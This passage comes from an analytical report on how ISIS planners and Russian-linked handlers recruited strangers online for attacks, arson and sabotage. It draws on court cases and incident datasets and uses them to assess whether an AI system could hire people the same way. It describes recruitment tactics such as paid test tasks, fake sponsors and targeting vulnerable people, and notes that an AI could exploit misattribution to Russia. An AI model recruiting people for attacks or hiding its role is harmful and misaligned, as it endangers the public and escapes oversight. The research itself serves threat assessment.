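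Other omissions make remote direction look more effective than it was. Like the court files, the plot counts leave out most people who ignored a planner or lost interest. A success rate per person approached would therefore be far lower than Dass's 11 percent per plot.

ISIS also chose its methods according to circumstance, so the death tolls are not directly comparable. Harry Sarfo, a German who had joined the group, said in a 2016 prison interview that ISIS found it harder to get operatives into North America and intended to recruit there through social media instead. He said the group expected Americans without criminal records to buy their own guns. Planners often worked with people ISIS could not train, in places it could not easily reach, so some of the difference in deaths reflects who the attackers were.

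Findings from these datasets can also become outdated quickly. In *Assessing Islamic State's Commitment to Attacking the West*, Nesser and Hegghammer (2015) examined plots in Western Europe, North America and Australia from January 2011 to June 2015. They found that more plots involved only sympathisers than involved returned foreign fighters, and judged that ISIS did not appear to be mounting centrally directed operations. But they warned that its resources and hints about future attacks were reasons for vigilance. The Paris attacks came five months after their data ended.

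### Why remote plots declined

The number of remotely planned ISIS plots fell sharply after 2016. Dass offers two explanations: the killing of important planners, mostly between 2015 and 2017, and the loss of most of ISIS's territory in the Middle East by around 2018. The killings fit the timing better, at least for the start of the decline. They also weaken Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman's argument that the method kept key operatives out of danger, since American aircraft could still kill planners in Raqqa whom European police couldn't reach.

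A few people accounted for much of the activity, so each of their deaths mattered. French authorities foiled 17 plots in 2016, and Kassim was reportedly behind more than half of them. A replacement would have needed to speak the right language, understand the country and have a reputation among its extremists.

Analysts already disagreed in early 2017 about whether planners needed territory. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman thought that planners mainly needed an internet connection and good encryption, and that they would probably emerge outside Syria and Iraq as ISIS shrank. They acknowledged that such planners would be more likely to be detected. Others thought these planners would also lack credibility. Hussain could present himself as a real member of ISIS partly because he was living under its rule. Someone sending the same messages from a flat in Europe might be a fantasist or a police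 officer, and a cautious recruit had no easy way to tell.

The later record mostly supports the second view. Dass thinks the group's fading image made it less attractive to potential attackers, and constant military pressure reduced its capacity to plan. Some planners remained, and those he describes from later years tend to be in conflict zones. For example, an alleged explosives expert in Iraq advised at least one of two 16-year-old Syrians whom police had arrested in Germany by September 2021. An AI system trying to recruit people for an attack would have no territory and no record of membership to point to, so this part of ISIS's appeal would be hard to copy.

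The number of would-be attackers fell less than the number of planners. Jihadists launched fewer attacks in Western Europe in 2018 than in the two years before, but if foiled plots are included, there were more plots in 2018 than in any year before 2015. Many people were evidently willing to plot without the celebrity planners of 2015 and 2016, which makes it harder to argue that those planners created the threat.

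### Khorasan Province and the Moscow attack

Islamic State Khorasan Province, the group's affiliate based in Afghanistan, has since taken up remote guidance. Dass cites a tally by the Washington Institute for Near East Policy of at least 15 Khorasan Province plots abroad, including in India, Iran, Germany, Qatar and Turkey. Nine were at a very advanced stage. Remote direction was important in only some of the 15 or more plots.

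Several of the clearer cases of remote direction ended in arrests. In December 2022 Turkish authorities detained two Central Asians who had allegedly received instructions from ISIS members in Afghanistan for an attack on New Year celebrations in Istanbul. A year later, two 16-year-olds in Kyrgyzstan were planning to attack a town square and a church. Investigators found correspondence with recruiters on the teenagers' phones.

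In April 2020 police arrested four Tajik men over a plot to attack US and NATO bases in Germany. The men had received instructions over Telegram from an operative called Abu Fatima, one of the two planners Dass links to the 2017 Stockholm attack.

The attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, would change the assessment of remote direction if planners directed it that way. On 22 March 2024 four Tajik nationals killed more than 130 people there, many times the toll of any attack in the table above. In an interrogation video posted online, one of them said that a preacher had contacted him over Telegram and offered him money. Other reports say that a Telegram group linked to Khorasan Province recruited the men, and that someone called "Sayfullo" directed them.

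This evidence is weak because a suspect's statement under interrogation in Russian custody is not reliable by itself, and nobody has publicly identified the people behind the online names. The attackers also allegedly belonged to a wider network in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where security forces found explosives and other weapons, and may have had links in Turkey and Tajikistan. Dass concludes that existing networks probably contributed significantly. If so, the Moscow attack combined online recruitment with in-person help. The offer of money is still notable because the ISIS recruits in the American cases had mostly volunteered out of conviction.

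Two other recent attacks are even weaker evidence of purely remote direction. Iranian reports say that one of the suicide bombers who struck Kerman in January 2024 had made contact with ISIS through Telegram but had also trained at a camp in Afghanistan. The man who attacked the Shah Cheragh shrine in 2023 had reportedly trained there for three months. American intelligence warned Iran before the Kerman attack and Russia before the Moscow attack, but it is unclear whether online messages revealed the plots.

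Remote guidance has become less organised. Planners once had assigned regions, but Dass describes a scattered network of sympathisers who now try to rally others online. He says their work falls short of formal planning.

By mid-2025, researchers had profiled 44 minors who had planned jihadist attacks in Europe since 2022, part of a generation that radicalises mainly online. *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State* cites a United Nations report on four cells that included 25 minors in total. They had met in the same online groups and, according to the UN, were in the final stages of preparing simultaneous attacks in several European cities. In a related Belgian case, the young people plotting attacks talked to each other online and made their own ISIS propaganda. It is unclear how many of them were involved in a plan to attack a concert hall.

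These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier counts because they cover suspects' ages and where they met, whereas the 2016 and 2017 counts measured how many plots involved instructions from an ISIS operative. In 2016 Hegghammer forecast that jihadist plots in Europe might rise in progressively higher peaks over the next decade, partly because clandestine groups would still be able to operate freely online. Europe has largely avoided major jihadist attacks in recent years, but his forecast was about plots, and police have continued to foil many of them.

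## Trials and investigations of arson and sabotage in Europe

Most of the people who took instructions from ISIS planners already admired the group. In more recent European cases, the recruits mostly wanted money, and several did not know whose interests they were serving. These cases are a better test of whether strangers will act for pay, because a sponsor with no cause or reputation to attract recruits would have to rely on people like these.

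Courts have sentenced people in three cases from 2024 and 2025: a warehouse fire in London, a fire at an IKEA store in Vilnius, and fires at property linked to Keir Starmer, then British prime minister. The record is less complete for two other cases, the incendiary parcels in the DHL and DPD courier networks and an explosion on the railway between Warsaw and Lublin. German investigators are still working on a sixth case, a failed drone attack at Leipzig airport in August 2026, but its main physical facts are settled.

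### The London warehouse fire

The best source on any of these cases is the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), in which Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb explained her sentences for six young men.

Dylan Earl, whose handlers later cut his fee, initiated the contact. In June 2023 he joined a small pro-Russian channel on Telegram and soon exchanged messages with two accounts linked to the Wagner mercenary group. A much larger channel, with over 500,000 subscribers, carried at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 for people in Europe willing to act against Ukraine's supporters. The advertisements directed them to one of the two accounts Earl messaged. Because subscribers are not necessarily applicants, the channel's size cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, which is also missing for the ISIS cases.

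Earl was 20 and lived with his parents in Leicester. He presented himself to the court as someone the handlers had groomed, but the judge did not accept this. He was running a profitable cocaine business when he met them, and she attributed his conduct mainly to "simple and ugly greed". He sometimes expressed support for Russia's war, but she thought this may have been role play. He also exaggerated his contacts and experience, and some of the handlers' replies suggested that they knew. They used him anyway, which fits the idea of a disposable agent.

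The promises of money are hard to reconcile. Earl was due to get £9,000, according to the BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*, and he told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Jake Reeves, the contact Earl passed the job to, told a probation officer that he was due £8,000. Nii Mensah, whom Reeves recruited, said Reeves had offered him £20,000. If both men told the truth, Earl's subordinates were promised about three times his own fee. Either the £9,000 was only Earl's share, or someone was offering money he did not expect to have. The judge found no evidence that Mensah ever received the money.

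The task was to burn a warehouse in Leyton, east London, from which two companies sent goods to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. On 20 March 2024 Earl offered the job to Reeves, who worked at Gatwick airport. Reeves passed it on to Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who found a driver through his mother. They set the fire that night.

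Only the upper part of this chain depended on the internet. Below Reeves, recruitment relied on friends and acquaintances, which helps explain how a team could form so quickly. A handler in Russia would have struggled to find three men and a car in south London within a day, but Earl and Reeves could do it for him.

Rose lit the fire while Mensah streamed it live to Earl. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage and took sixty firefighters to put out. A lorry driver who was in his cab beside the building tried to fight it, and residents of nearby flats had to leave, but nobody was hurt. Security cameras recorded Mensah and Rose, and Rose dropped a large knife at the scene.

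The judge said the handlers criticised the men for carrying out the arson clumsily and apparently refused to pay in full. This is consistent with the BBC's explanation that Earl had acted too early, as is one handler's later instruction that he must clear the place and time of the next fire in advance. Withholding money afterwards was a rather weak form of control, because it could not stop the men from doing the job badly or too soon.

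Earl was already working on bigger jobs. The day after the fire, he told a contact about a £35,000 job to burn a warehouse in the Czech Republic. He also commissioned video reconnaissance of a Mayfair restaurant and wine shop owned by Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman who had criticised President Putin, and discussed kidnapping him. Earl wanted more capable people for these jobs. He asked Ashton Evans, a customer who dealt drugs in Wales, if Evans could put him in touch with the IRA or the Kinahan crime family. Evans said he could help with the Kinahans.

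It is difficult to know how serious Earl's helpers were. Evans later told police that he had been pretending to cooperate with Earl to get a refund on poor-quality drugs. Reeves similarly said he had been trying to get his unpaid fee, and the judge accepted that he may have hoped to trick Earl into paying him. Both men had an obvious reason to play down their part. Still, a handler abroad reading Earl's reports could hardly have told a committed accomplice from someone humouring Earl for money.

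Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah just over a week later. They arrested Rose and Asmena in August. The judge sentenced all six men in October 2025:

| Defendant | Part in the case | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Dealt with the Wagner accounts, ordered the fire, prepared the Mayfair attacks | 23 years: 17 in custody and 6 on extended licence |
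| Jake Reeves | Passed on the job and joined the later plot | 10 years for the arson, one of them on licence, plus 3 for agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service |
| Nii Mensah | Assembled the team and filmed the fire | 10 years, one of them on licence |
| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | 9 years, one of them on licence, plus 10 months for the knife |
| Ugnius Asmena | Found the driver and waited in the car | 8 years, one of them on licence |
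| Ashton Evans | Knew of the plots and told nobody | 7 years, one of them on licence, plus 3 for dealing cocaine |

Earl's 17 years in custody consist of nine for the arson, six for preparing the Mayfair attacks and two for the cocaine. The jury acquitted the driver.

### How the National Security Act reached the recruits

Earl and Reeves were the first people convicted under Britain's National Security Act 2023 for activity linked to a foreign state, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Parliament designed the Act partly for cases where a state uses third parties rather than its own spies. The Act played a smaller part in this case than the publicity might suggest.

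Both men's convictions under the Act were for conduct after the warehouse fire, not for the fire itself. Earl admitted an offence under section 18 over the Mayfair plot. That section covers preparation for certain harmful acts on behalf of a foreign power and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Reeves admitted agreeing to accept a benefit from a foreign intelligence service, an offence under section 17 with a maximum sentence of ten years. By then he had learned who was behind the fire. The judge left another charge against Earl, of assisting a foreign intelligence service, on the file without a verdict.

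For the fire itself, all five men were guilty of aggravated arson, an offence much older than the National Security Act and unrelated to spying. The Act applied only at sentencing, through section 31's "foreign power condition". The condition is met if the conduct is for or on behalf of a foreign power and the person knows this, or ought reasonably to know it from other things he knows. The judge must then treat the offence as more serious.

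Earl met the condition. The prosecution accepted that Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena had not known the purpose of the fire until afterwards, and did not ask the judge to apply the condition to them. A recruit who does not know the purpose of an attack can therefore fall outside the part of the law that Parliament wrote to deal with foreign sponsors.

Prosecutors also asked the judge to find that the arson had a terrorist connection, which makes an offence more serious, and to apply this finding to all five men. Counsel for Reeves objected that a man with no terrorist purpose has not committed terrorism, and that it was unfair to let Earl's knowledge count against people who did not share it. The judge disagreed, because the test under the relevant section of the Sentencing Act 2020 is whether the offence was in fact an act of terrorism, and the section does not mention what the offender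 knew.

The judge gave the example of a burglar who steals a locked case to order. The harm is slight if the case holds somebody's lunch, but the crime is much worse if it holds medicine for a gravely ill patient, even though the burglar had no idea what was inside. He took that risk when he agreed to do the job for money. However, she also held that a man's ignorance should limit how much the terrorist connection added to his sentence, and she called the addition moderate for the three who went to the warehouse.

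Ignorance helped these recruits a little, but Asmena was still sentenced to eight years for a fire whose purpose nobody had told him. It may help future recruits less, because as cases like this become better known, a man who accepts cash from a stranger on Telegram to burn a Ukrainian business will find it harder to claim that he could not have guessed who was paying.

### The Vilnius IKEA fire

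The main defendant in Vilnius was Daniil Bardadim, a Ukrainian who was a minor at the time of the fire. He had left Ukraine after the Russian invasion and joined the plot in Poland, according to Polskie Radio's *Lithuania sentences teenager for Ikea arson linked to Russian intelligence* (2025). His contact with the organisers was at least partly in person. According to prosecutors cited in ABC News' *Lithuania says Russian military intelligence was behind an arson attack*, he and another person agreed to the job at a secret meeting in Warsaw.

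Two recruits were promised €10,000 and a BMW to burn and blow up shopping centres in Lithuania and Latvia. A larger group behind them coordinated its work through encrypted messages on social networks, according to court documents and prosecutors' statements described by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.

Bardadim left a device in the IKEA store, and it went off in the early hours of 9 May 2024, when the building was closed. The fire was soon out and nobody was hurt, according to The Moscow Times' *Lithuania Jails Ukrainian for Carrying Out Arson Attack Blamed on Russia* (2025). Euronews' *Lithuania says Russian military intelligence behind Ikea arson attack in Vilnius* reports that he filmed the fire, sent off the footage and went back to Warsaw, where he collected the car. The Insider's *Lithuania convicts 18-year old Ukrainian for IKEA arson ordered by Russian intelligence* reports that the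 organisers did not deliver the promised payment, presumably meaning the cash rather than the car.

A used car was apparently enough to keep Bardadim interested. Days after the fire, he allegedly picked up explosives and detonators for more attacks on shopping centres, and police arrested him while he was planning one in Riga. The explosives are an important difference from the London case, because somebody had to obtain or make them and get them to him. Earl's team needed only things that ordinary shops and petrol stations sell.

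In November 2025 the Vilnius court sentenced Bardadim to three years and four months for offences that included a terrorist act and illegal possession of explosives, as Euronews (2025) reports. The judge also found that he had attempted an attack in Šiauliai, a city with a NATO airbase. Prosecutors had asked for four years. The sentence looks very light compared with those in London, but he was under 18 at the time of the offence and admitted his guilt.

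Bardadim did not contest the charges, so the court used a shortened procedure, according to Perminas (2025), in *Prosecutors seek four-year jail term for Ukrainian over Vilnius Ikea arson attack*. The prosecutor, Tomas Uldukis, said after the verdict that Bardadim had acted in the interests of the GRU, and Euronews reports that the court found he had acted on behalf of Russian security services. But the defence had little reason to test the evidence of Russian involvement. Bardadim, a teenager who met his contacts in Warsaw, may not have known for certain who employed them.

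### The parcels of July 2024

A Lithuanian man in his fifties, whom the authorities have identified only as A.Š., allegedly posted four parcels in Vilnius on 19 July 2024. The parcels held incendiary devices hidden in everyday goods, according to LRT's *Lithuania says it busted Russian-linked network that planned terror attacks in Europe* (2025). Sources document less about how the organisers found him and their other helpers, and what they offered them, than they do for the London and Vilnius fires.

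The last person in the chain only had to hand over a parcel at a courier's counter, which anyone can do. This makes the plot closer than the warehouse fire to Yudkowsky's scenario of a single errand, but here other people had already done the skilled work of designing the devices, assembling them and getting them to Vilnius.

Accounts of the result differ slightly. Euronews (2025), citing the prosecutors' statement, reports that two parcels travelled to Britain on DHL cargo planes. One exploded in a warehouse in Birmingham, and the other failed to go off because of a technical fault. Two more went towards Poland with DPD. One of these caught fire at a logistics centre in Leipzig and the other in a delivery truck in Poland. But The Insider's *Drone with detonator found near Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport* places the Leipzig explosion at the airport, shortly before the parcel was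 due to be loaded onto a DHL aircraft.

If so, the fire broke out on the ground rather than in flight largely because of timing. Lithuanian security officials have said that all four parcels were a test for a plot to set off explosions on cargo flights to the United States, according to a Reuters report by Sytas. This claim is about what the organisers intended, so it depends on intelligence that the public cannot check.

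Prosecutors say that Russian citizens with ties to military intelligence organised and supervised the parcel operation. They have issued international warrants for three men, including a Ukrainian, Daniil Gromov, who also had Russian papers in another name. Several of the coordinators also had links to the IKEA fire, according to Polskie Radio. If that is right, the same network produced both the fire and the parcels, and an estimate of how often remote recruitment works should not count them as independent successes.

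By November 2025 Lithuania had identified 16 suspects. A court had approved the detention of nine of them, and another was in custody in Estonia, according to LRT's *Lithuania identifies 16 suspects in terrorism probe of explosives* (2025). Those charged by then included citizens of Russia, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Ukraine. Five defendants were on trial in Poland in August 2026. Until the courts rule, the accounts of who did what are prosecutors' allegations.

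### The fires at property linked to Keir Starmer

This case comes closest to a handler working entirely online. Someone who called himself El Money recruited Roman Lavrynovych, a Ukrainian in his early twenties living in Britain, over Telegram. He promised money, gave the locations of the targets, sent detailed instructions and told Lavrynovych to film the results. Over several days in May 2025, Lavrynovych set fire to a car and two properties connected with Starmer. Global News reported on the trial and the sentences.

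Lavrynovych had done smaller jobs for money before. Messages on his phone described painting over car windscreens and putting up anti-Islam posters in Muslim areas of London. Prosecutors did not charge him over these jobs, and police said they would investigate. In *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026), Jan Pad'ourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, describes a similar progression, in which recruiters look for people with personal or social difficulties, or even known criminals, and start them on something simple. Small tasks also let a handler test whether a stranger follows instructions, which is useful when the two will never meet.

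The only intermediary was Stanislav Carpiuc, a Romanian citizen. He was supposed to arrange the payment and find someone to film the fires, but the payment never came.

The fires did no major damage and injured nobody, but the third could have been much worse. Smoke filled the house where Starmer had lived before he became prime minister, and his sister-in-law was staying there with her family. She said the smoke left her struggling to breathe.

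In 2026, after a six-week trial, the judge sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years in prison and Carpiuc to two. He called Lavrynovych a "useful idiot" who had been "easily bought", and described his intellectual functioning as significantly low. Lavrynovych's lawyer largely accepted this description and called him "low-hanging fruit". Finding someone so easily recruited is a large part of a handler's task, although the same limitations probably made Lavrynovych easier to catch.

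The two men were convicted of conspiracy to damage property by fire. Prosecutors did not need to prove that the men had a foreign sponsor, and the trial did not establish that they had one. Nobody has publicly identified El Money, and prosecutors have not charged him. Dominic Murphy, who led the early investigation as head of the Metropolitan Police's counterterrorism command, said that El Money spoke Russian, was probably in Russia and used methods very similar to those of Russian intelligence. The Home Office did not reply when reporters asked whether the government planned to attribute the fires to Russia.

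### The railway explosion in Poland

In November 2025 an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, which carries supplies towards Ukraine. Nobody was hurt. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that the suspects were two Ukrainians who had worked with Russian intelligence for a long time. They had entered Poland from Belarus and returned there before the police could arrest them. A court in Lviv had already convicted one of them, in his absence, of sabotage in Ukraine.

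Tusk mainly described who the men were. He did not mention an online approach to a stranger or an agreed fee, so it is unclear how the men were contacted or what they were promised. If the suspects had years of contact with an intelligence service, they had little in common with Asmena or Lavrynovych, and the attack is weak evidence about remote recruitment. It is still a useful comparison because, if Poland is right, Russia seems to have used people it already knew, rather than beginners, to blow up a railway line and get away.

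The Polish government could name a sponsor at once, but the men's escape meant they could not be tried, unlike the suspects in the British and Lithuanian cases.

### The failed attack at Leipzig airport

Late on 4 August 2026, staff at Leipzig/Halle airport found a drone with explosives and a detonator lying near Ukrainian cargo aircraft. The airport is a logistics hub for NATO and for Ukraine's Antonov Airlines. According to *Germany blames Russia for attempted airport drone attack* (Burke and Ford, 2026), a second drone may have hit a DHL aircraft nearby, and German media later reported a third that also carried explosives.

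The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that German interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said the device pointed to great technical expertise and painstaking planning, but that the people who carried out the plan seemed to be "low-level" agents. If so, the labour was divided as in the parcel plot, with experts responsible for the equipment and expendable people near the target.

The suspects' reported backgrounds make them seem less like random strangers. German media described one as a Russian-born man with a Latvian passport and the other as a Belarusian with a Russian passport who was already known to the security services. The Greek site Newsbeast's *Εντοπίστηκαν δύο ύποπτοι για την απόπειρα επίθεσης με drone στη Λειψία* summarises these reports and adds that Germany will probably be unable to detain them. Federal prosecutors, who are investigating an attempt to cause an explosion, declined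 to comment on the two men, according to dpa's *Sprengstoff-Drohne* (2026).

By early November the federal police had confirmed that they had identified two suspects and were looking for a third person. Investigators had found what they believed was the launch site, and more equipment elsewhere. dpa-AFX's *Drohnenangriff in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the unidentified person rode an electric bicycle around the area between 31 July and 4 August, wearing a thick jacket and gloves.

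These facts establish that several people on the ground took part in a serious attempt. It is still unclear how they were recruited and whether it happened online, so the case should not yet count as evidence for or against remote recruitment.

On 1 September, before any trial, the German government declared Russia responsible for the attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport, citing the police investigation, the pattern of the crime and intelligence. It summoned the Russian ambassador and announced the closure of the consulate in Bonn. PBS News' *Germany blames Russia for attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* reports that Dobrindt said people had acted on behalf of Russian state entities but did not specify which entities. Putin replied that somebody had planted the proof.

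### Harm and organisation on the ground

The cases become more dangerous as the number of people and the amount of equipment near the target go up, though the relationship is rough:

| Case | People and equipment on the ground | Physical result | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer fires, 2025 | One arsonist and a middleman | Little damage, smoke in an occupied house | Sentences of 7 and 2 years |
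| London warehouse, 2024 | Two organisers, three arsonists and a driver | About £1.3 million of damage | Six sentences, the longest 23 years |
| Vilnius IKEA, 2024 | Two recruits, a meeting in Warsaw, explosives | A fire that was quickly out | 3 years and 4 months |
| Courier parcels, 2024 | A sender, device makers and coordinators in several countries | Fires or explosions in three countries | Five defendants on trial in Poland |
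| Warsaw–Lublin railway, 2025 | Two suspects with reported intelligence ties, explosives | Damaged track | Suspects left for Belarus |
| Leipzig airport, 2026 | Two suspects, a third person sought, armed drones | The attack failed | Investigation continues |

The London warehouse fire did much more damage than the IKEA attack, although the men who carried it out had no explosives and no training. But a fire on a loaded cargo plane, or explosives among parked aircraft, could do far more harm than a warehouse fire at night, and those plots required people who could build the equipment and move it across borders.

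The London fire is less of an exception than it seems. None of the men who went to the warehouse had special skills, but they formed a small organisation with a recruiter, a driver, and Earl, who acted as something like a project manager. Lavrynovych worked largely alone and achieved the least.

The simplest fires are the most relevant precedent for an AI system without people of its own, because they show that messages and a promise of money can be enough to get a building burned. The parcel plot shows that a sponsor who also has specialists can do much more. But a new sponsor would first have to recruit those specialists, and nothing in these cases suggests that anyone found one through a Telegram advertisement.

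### The gap between a guilty recruit and a proven sponsor

Criminal courts are good at deciding who lit a fire but rarely have to decide who ordered it. Even in the London case, which produced the strongest finding about a sponsor, the jury did not have to rule on Russia's role, because motive is not an element of aggravated arson. The judge stated that Wagner had commissioned the attack and had by then come under the direct control of the Russian leadership. Earl had pleaded guilty, and no one from Wagner was in court to dispute this. The finding still has a solid basis, because the judge could draw on Earl's messages and his admission that he had acted for a foreign power in the later plot. She also noted that no Russian national had been exposed to discovery or capture.

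The evidence is much weaker in the other cases. In Lithuania, a defendant pleaded guilty and was convicted, and a prosecutor has named the GRU. The parcel case has produced warrants and an allegation. For the Starmer fires, the evidence is a senior police officer's opinion about an unidentified man. Poland and Germany have made formal accusations that depend partly on intelligence, and neither had convicted an attacker when it made them.

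Governments do not reserve their strongest accusations for cases that end in convictions. Germany closed a consulate over an attack for which it had arrested nobody. A British court convicted two men of burning property linked to the country's prime minister, but the government did not publicly say who was behind the attacks. Governments can act on intelligence that would never reach a jury, and they also have to consider what they would do after naming a culprit.

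Several of these attributions rely on resemblance to known Russian activity. Murphy compared El Money's methods with those of Russian services, and the German ministers pointed to components and tactics familiar from other Russian operations. Components are fairly good evidence, because explosives and drone parts can be traced to their source. Recruitment style is much weaker evidence, because many people outside Russia speak Russian and the practice of offering strangers money on Telegram to commit and film arson is now public knowledge.

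A criminal group or another state could copy this method of recruitment, and investigators might well blame Moscow. An AI system that hired people in the same way could benefit from the same mistake, but only up to a point. Police in London traced everyone from the man who lit the fire to Earl, who took the orders, and Earl's phone still held his conversations with the accounts directing him.

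## Datasets of incidents and recruits in Europe

Court cases describe a handful of recruits in detail, but they can't show whether Dylan Earl or Roman Lavrynovych was typical. Several research groups have tried to find out by collecting every case they could. Their datasets give a fairly good picture of who the recruits were and how they worked together. However, their published findings don't include how many recruits first heard about the work from a stranger online, which is the number that would help most in a comparison with AI.

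### What each dataset counts

The most detailed dataset comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch think tank, and the policy institute GLOBSEC. It covers attempted murders, assaults, abductions, arson, explosions, sabotage, vandalism and public disorder, according to Radio Svoboda's *С 2022 года Кремль провёл в Европе больше 150 гибридных атак*. The researchers add an incident only when a completed investigation or other evidence lets them "confidently" attribute it to Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) gives the total as 151 incidents and 172 people by February 2026.

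*Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) uses a Leiden University dataset that counts only people. It analyses 145 individuals who took part in sabotage, arson and other disruptive activities.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington keeps a much shorter list of attacks, even though it includes electronic attacks and damage done with anchors. CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* counts 12 attacks in 2023 and 34 in 2024. It says attacks quadrupled from 2022 to 2023, which implies three in 2022.

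The Associated Press (AP) map of sabotage in Europe includes an incident when Western officials link it to Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus (Associated Press' *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign*). The first version, in March 2025, had 59 incidents, including cyberattacks, propaganda and espionage (Associated Press' *This AP map shows sabotage across Europe*). By December the total was 145, according to an AP article in Daily Sabah.

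| Dataset | Inclusion rule | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT–GLOBSEC | Physical attacks, plots and vandalism that the researchers confidently attribute to Russia | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 incidents, 172 people |
| Schuurman | People who carried out or supported covert Russian operations as low-level agents | 2022 to 2025 | 145 people |
| CSIS | Russian attacks in Europe, including electronic attacks | 2022 to 2024 | 3, 12 and 34 attacks in successive years |
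| Associated Press | Incidents that Western officials link to Russia, its proxies or Belarus | February 2022 to December 2025 | 145 incidents |

The AP and ICCT–GLOBSEC totals are close only by coincidence. AP's list includes hacking and propaganda, and an official's accusation is enough for an incident to qualify. Daly writes in *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* that the ICCT–GLOBSEC list leaves out drones in NATO airspace and damage to cables in the Baltic Sea.

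Other comparisons show how much incident counts depend on the inclusion rule. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, recorded 61 incidents between September and December 2025, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*. ICCT and GLOBSEC found only 12 for the whole second half of 2025 and early 2026.

The gap is wider still for Germany, where security agencies recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, compared with an ICCT–GLOBSEC total of 15 over four years. The 320 include repeated sightings of unidentified drones near airports and military sites, so many may have had nothing to do with Russia. A strict inclusion rule leaves out real operations whose perpetrators haven't been caught, but loosening it is likely to bring in some ordinary crimes and stray drones.

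*Testing the waters* (2025), by the armed-conflict monitoring organisation ACLED, describes another public dataset, which maps incidents where covert Russian involvement is strongly suspected.

All the counts that cover 2024 show a sharp rise from 2023. CSIS found that attacks nearly tripled, and bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026) reports an even steeper increase. The similarity of these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the compilers all rely heavily on the same arrests, trials and official statements.

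### Late disclosure

Governments often reveal an incident only when an investigation ends, so recent totals keep changing. ICCT and GLOBSEC added 41 incidents between their first report in September 2025 and their update in February 2026. Only 12 of these had happened since mid-2025. One dated from 2023, 20 from 2024 and eight from early 2025.

The counts are not sound evidence of either a surge or a collapse in the campaign. The Insider's *Number of Russia-linked hybrid attacks in Europe has increased sharply since mid-2025* treated the 41 additions as a surge, while comparing the 12 recent incidents with the 64 that the researchers now count for 2024 could suggest a collapse. ICCT warns that the true number is probably higher, particularly for the latest months.

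The newest count, from IISS, has a similar problem. It found that sabotage rose by 16 percent in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14 and incidents involving explosives from four to 11. Arson's share of all recorded incidents rose from 7 to 16 percent, and the share involving explosives from 4 to 12 percent. These figures imply that the total number of incidents fell from about 100 to about 90, so the 16 percent rise presumably refers to a narrower category. The Insider does report that sabotage increased while Russia's overall intelligence activity declined.

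The numbers are also small enough for one active cell to change the trend. In September and October 2026, attackers targeted Starlink satellite equipment in Poland, Bulgaria and Lithuania. German police arrested two Turkish citizens at Poland's request, and the four countries planned a joint investigation, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals, threats remain*. Only the first attack, in Poland on 23 September, falls within the year that IISS counted. But if one group carried out all the attacks, it was responsible for at least three in under a month, compared with 14 arson attacks across Europe in that whole year.

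### Who the recruits were

About 95 percent of the 172 people in the ICCT–GLOBSEC dataset had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Russian intelligence officers appear in only one case, and people with ties to the services appear in nine others. Forty-four people, or 26 percent, had a criminal record, for offences ranging from petty crimes to murder.

Around half of the identified recruits did not live in the country they attacked. They travelled there for the job, many from Moldova, Serbia or Bulgaria, and left immediately afterwards. ICCT argues that travellers are probably harder to catch than residents. If so, the dataset misses more of them, and their true share is higher than half.

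Few of the recruits were teenagers, contrary to the common image. Eleven of the 172 were under 18 and another 14 were between 18 and 21, about 15 percent in total. Schuurman found that low-level agents were typically in their mid-thirties. The largest group ICCT describes is people from former Soviet states living elsewhere in Europe, most often Ukrainians who had fled the war. Many were unemployed, in debt or in manual jobs.

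Money was the main motive, but ICCT identified a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 people, or 15 percent, including "the group led by Dylan Earl". In court, however, the judge attributed Earl's conduct mainly to greed, and the prosecution accepted that the other men had not known the purpose of the fire. ICCT seems to have misjudged this group's motives, which researchers working from public sources often have to guess.

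According to Radio Svoboda, 58 percent of the recruits knew who was really coordinating them. The rest are relevant to any sponsor that would want to conceal what it is, as an AI system might. Some of them may have lied, since defendants have a legal reason to claim ignorance. But even if half of these claims were false, dozens of people would have done the work without knowing whom it served.

Handlers also sometimes invented a sponsor. After one recruit failed to burn down a house, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. ICCT does not report whether anyone accepted the offer. It also describes a network of Russian-backed Telegram channels in Britain whose operators posed as far-right extremists and offered money for attacks on mosques and police vehicles. ICCT links that network to graffiti on several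 Islamic sites in London in January 2025. This way, handlers could recruit people who already hated the target but might have refused to help Russia.

### First contact with a stranger

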